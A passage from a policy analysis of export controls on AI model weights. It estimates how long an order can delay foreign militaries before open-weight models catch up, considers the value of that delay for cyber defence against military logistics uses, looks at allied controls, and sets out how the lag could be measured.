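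Rivals also need less compute over time to match a given model. If training efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer can match a model six months later with 1/√6, or 41%, of the original training operations. The rival model may also be cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and would have paid $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at list prices.

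### What an order can buy

An order can deny a foreign army a restricted model's added ability only until an open-weight model matches it. If that happens six months after the restricted model's release, and officials issue the order two months after release, the order delays the army by at most four months. If the army downloaded the weights before the order, the delay is zero.

| Time until an open-weight model matches the restricted one | Order after 3 days | Order after 2 months | Order after 6 months |
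|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability) | 61 days | About 3 days | None |
| 4 months (AISI's lower figure for cyber) | Almost 4 months | 2 months | None |
| 7 months (AISI's upper figure for cyber) | Almost 7 months | 5 months | 1 month |

A standing license requirement avoids the delay T, but it can't hold back a foreign army beyond the day an equally capable model becomes available. Private testing helps in both cases. If officials learn of a dangerous ability two months before release, they can have the order ready the day the model comes out.

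The calculation still overstates the benefit of controls, because open-weight models usually catch up gradually. Suppose the logistics model at first produces 12 more workable plans per 100 than the best open-weight model, and the gap shrinks by 2 a month. The total advantage over the six months is half of 6 × 12, or 36 "plan-months". After two months the gap is down to 8, so an order issued then can prevent only half of 4 × 8, or 16. Waiting for a third of the six months therefore loses more than half of the benefit.

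In June 2026, Commerce imposed controls on Mythos 5 on the third day after its release, and Lutnick lifted them after 18 days. If he had kept them in place until November 4, he could have denied foreign users the model for 145 days before they could download a comparable one, or somewhat fewer, since Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

### When a few months are worth having

Supporters of controls can reply that a delay helps if defenders use it. AISI calls the lag a preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Once a company has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the update, attackers can't exploit that flaw on those customers' systems, even with a later model. Suppose a security team uses the restricted model to find 1,000 serious flaws and can fix ten a day.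 It needs 100 days, so it would finish within a four-month delay but still have about 400 flaws left after two months.

The argument depends on defenders having the model while attackers don't. An order that cuts off everyone, as the June order did at first, wastes the delay because defenders can't use the model either. Defenders also have to fix vulnerabilities quickly enough. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes an "onslaught of critical vulnerability disclosures" in October 2026 that strained emergency response teams. He sees their effort as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

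Software fixes can even help attackers for a while. Mozilla publishes changes to the code of its Firefox browser before all users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Restricting an American model does nothing about this danger, because anyone can already download GLM-5.3. Defenders have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and getting the update to users.

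Conventional military uplift has no equivalent of a patch. Four months without the logistics model could matter a great deal to an army during an offensive, and its opponent could use the time to train or move supplies. In peacetime, the army would get equally good plans four months later. A short delay is therefore usually worth more after a finding about cyber operations than after one about logistics, unless a war is under way or expected soon.

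### Would allied controls help?

No American ally is publicly known to have adopted a license requirement for model weights like the one BIS withdrew, and model weights are not on the Wassenaar control lists. Russia can block any addition to those lists because the members decide by consensus. Allies could still act together outside Wassenaar, as they did in 2024, when the United States, Britain, Japan and several others adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology.

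Matching controls would stop a developer from avoiding American law by moving to London or Tokyo, but they would not bind Moonshot or Zhipu, whose models are the most likely substitutes today. China's draft export controls exempt technology already public, although the House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If China did that, American controls on weights could cause much longer delays, at least for countries other than China.

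### Measuring the delay

Evaluators would need to measure the lag directly to settle the dispute for military planning. They could repeat the logistics study with the restricted model and the best open-weight model available at the time, using similar officers in each study. They could use monthly benchmark scores to decide when another full study was worthwhile. The lag would end when the restricted model's advantage fell below a threshold officials had set in advance.

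Officials would also have to record how long after a model's release each order was issued. If the lag for conventional tasks were two months and orders usually took two months, restricting American models would achieve almost nothing, and supporters of chip controls would have the stronger case. If the lag were a year, even a slow order could deny a foreign army some capability for most of that time.

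It is harder to tell whether a restriction itself lengthens the lag. Evaluators could compare how quickly Chinese developers improved after losing access to American models with the progress of similar developers that kept it. A clear slowdown in the first group would suggest that controls on access delay rival developers as well as users. If both groups improved equally fast, L − T would be a fair estimate of the most an order could achieve.
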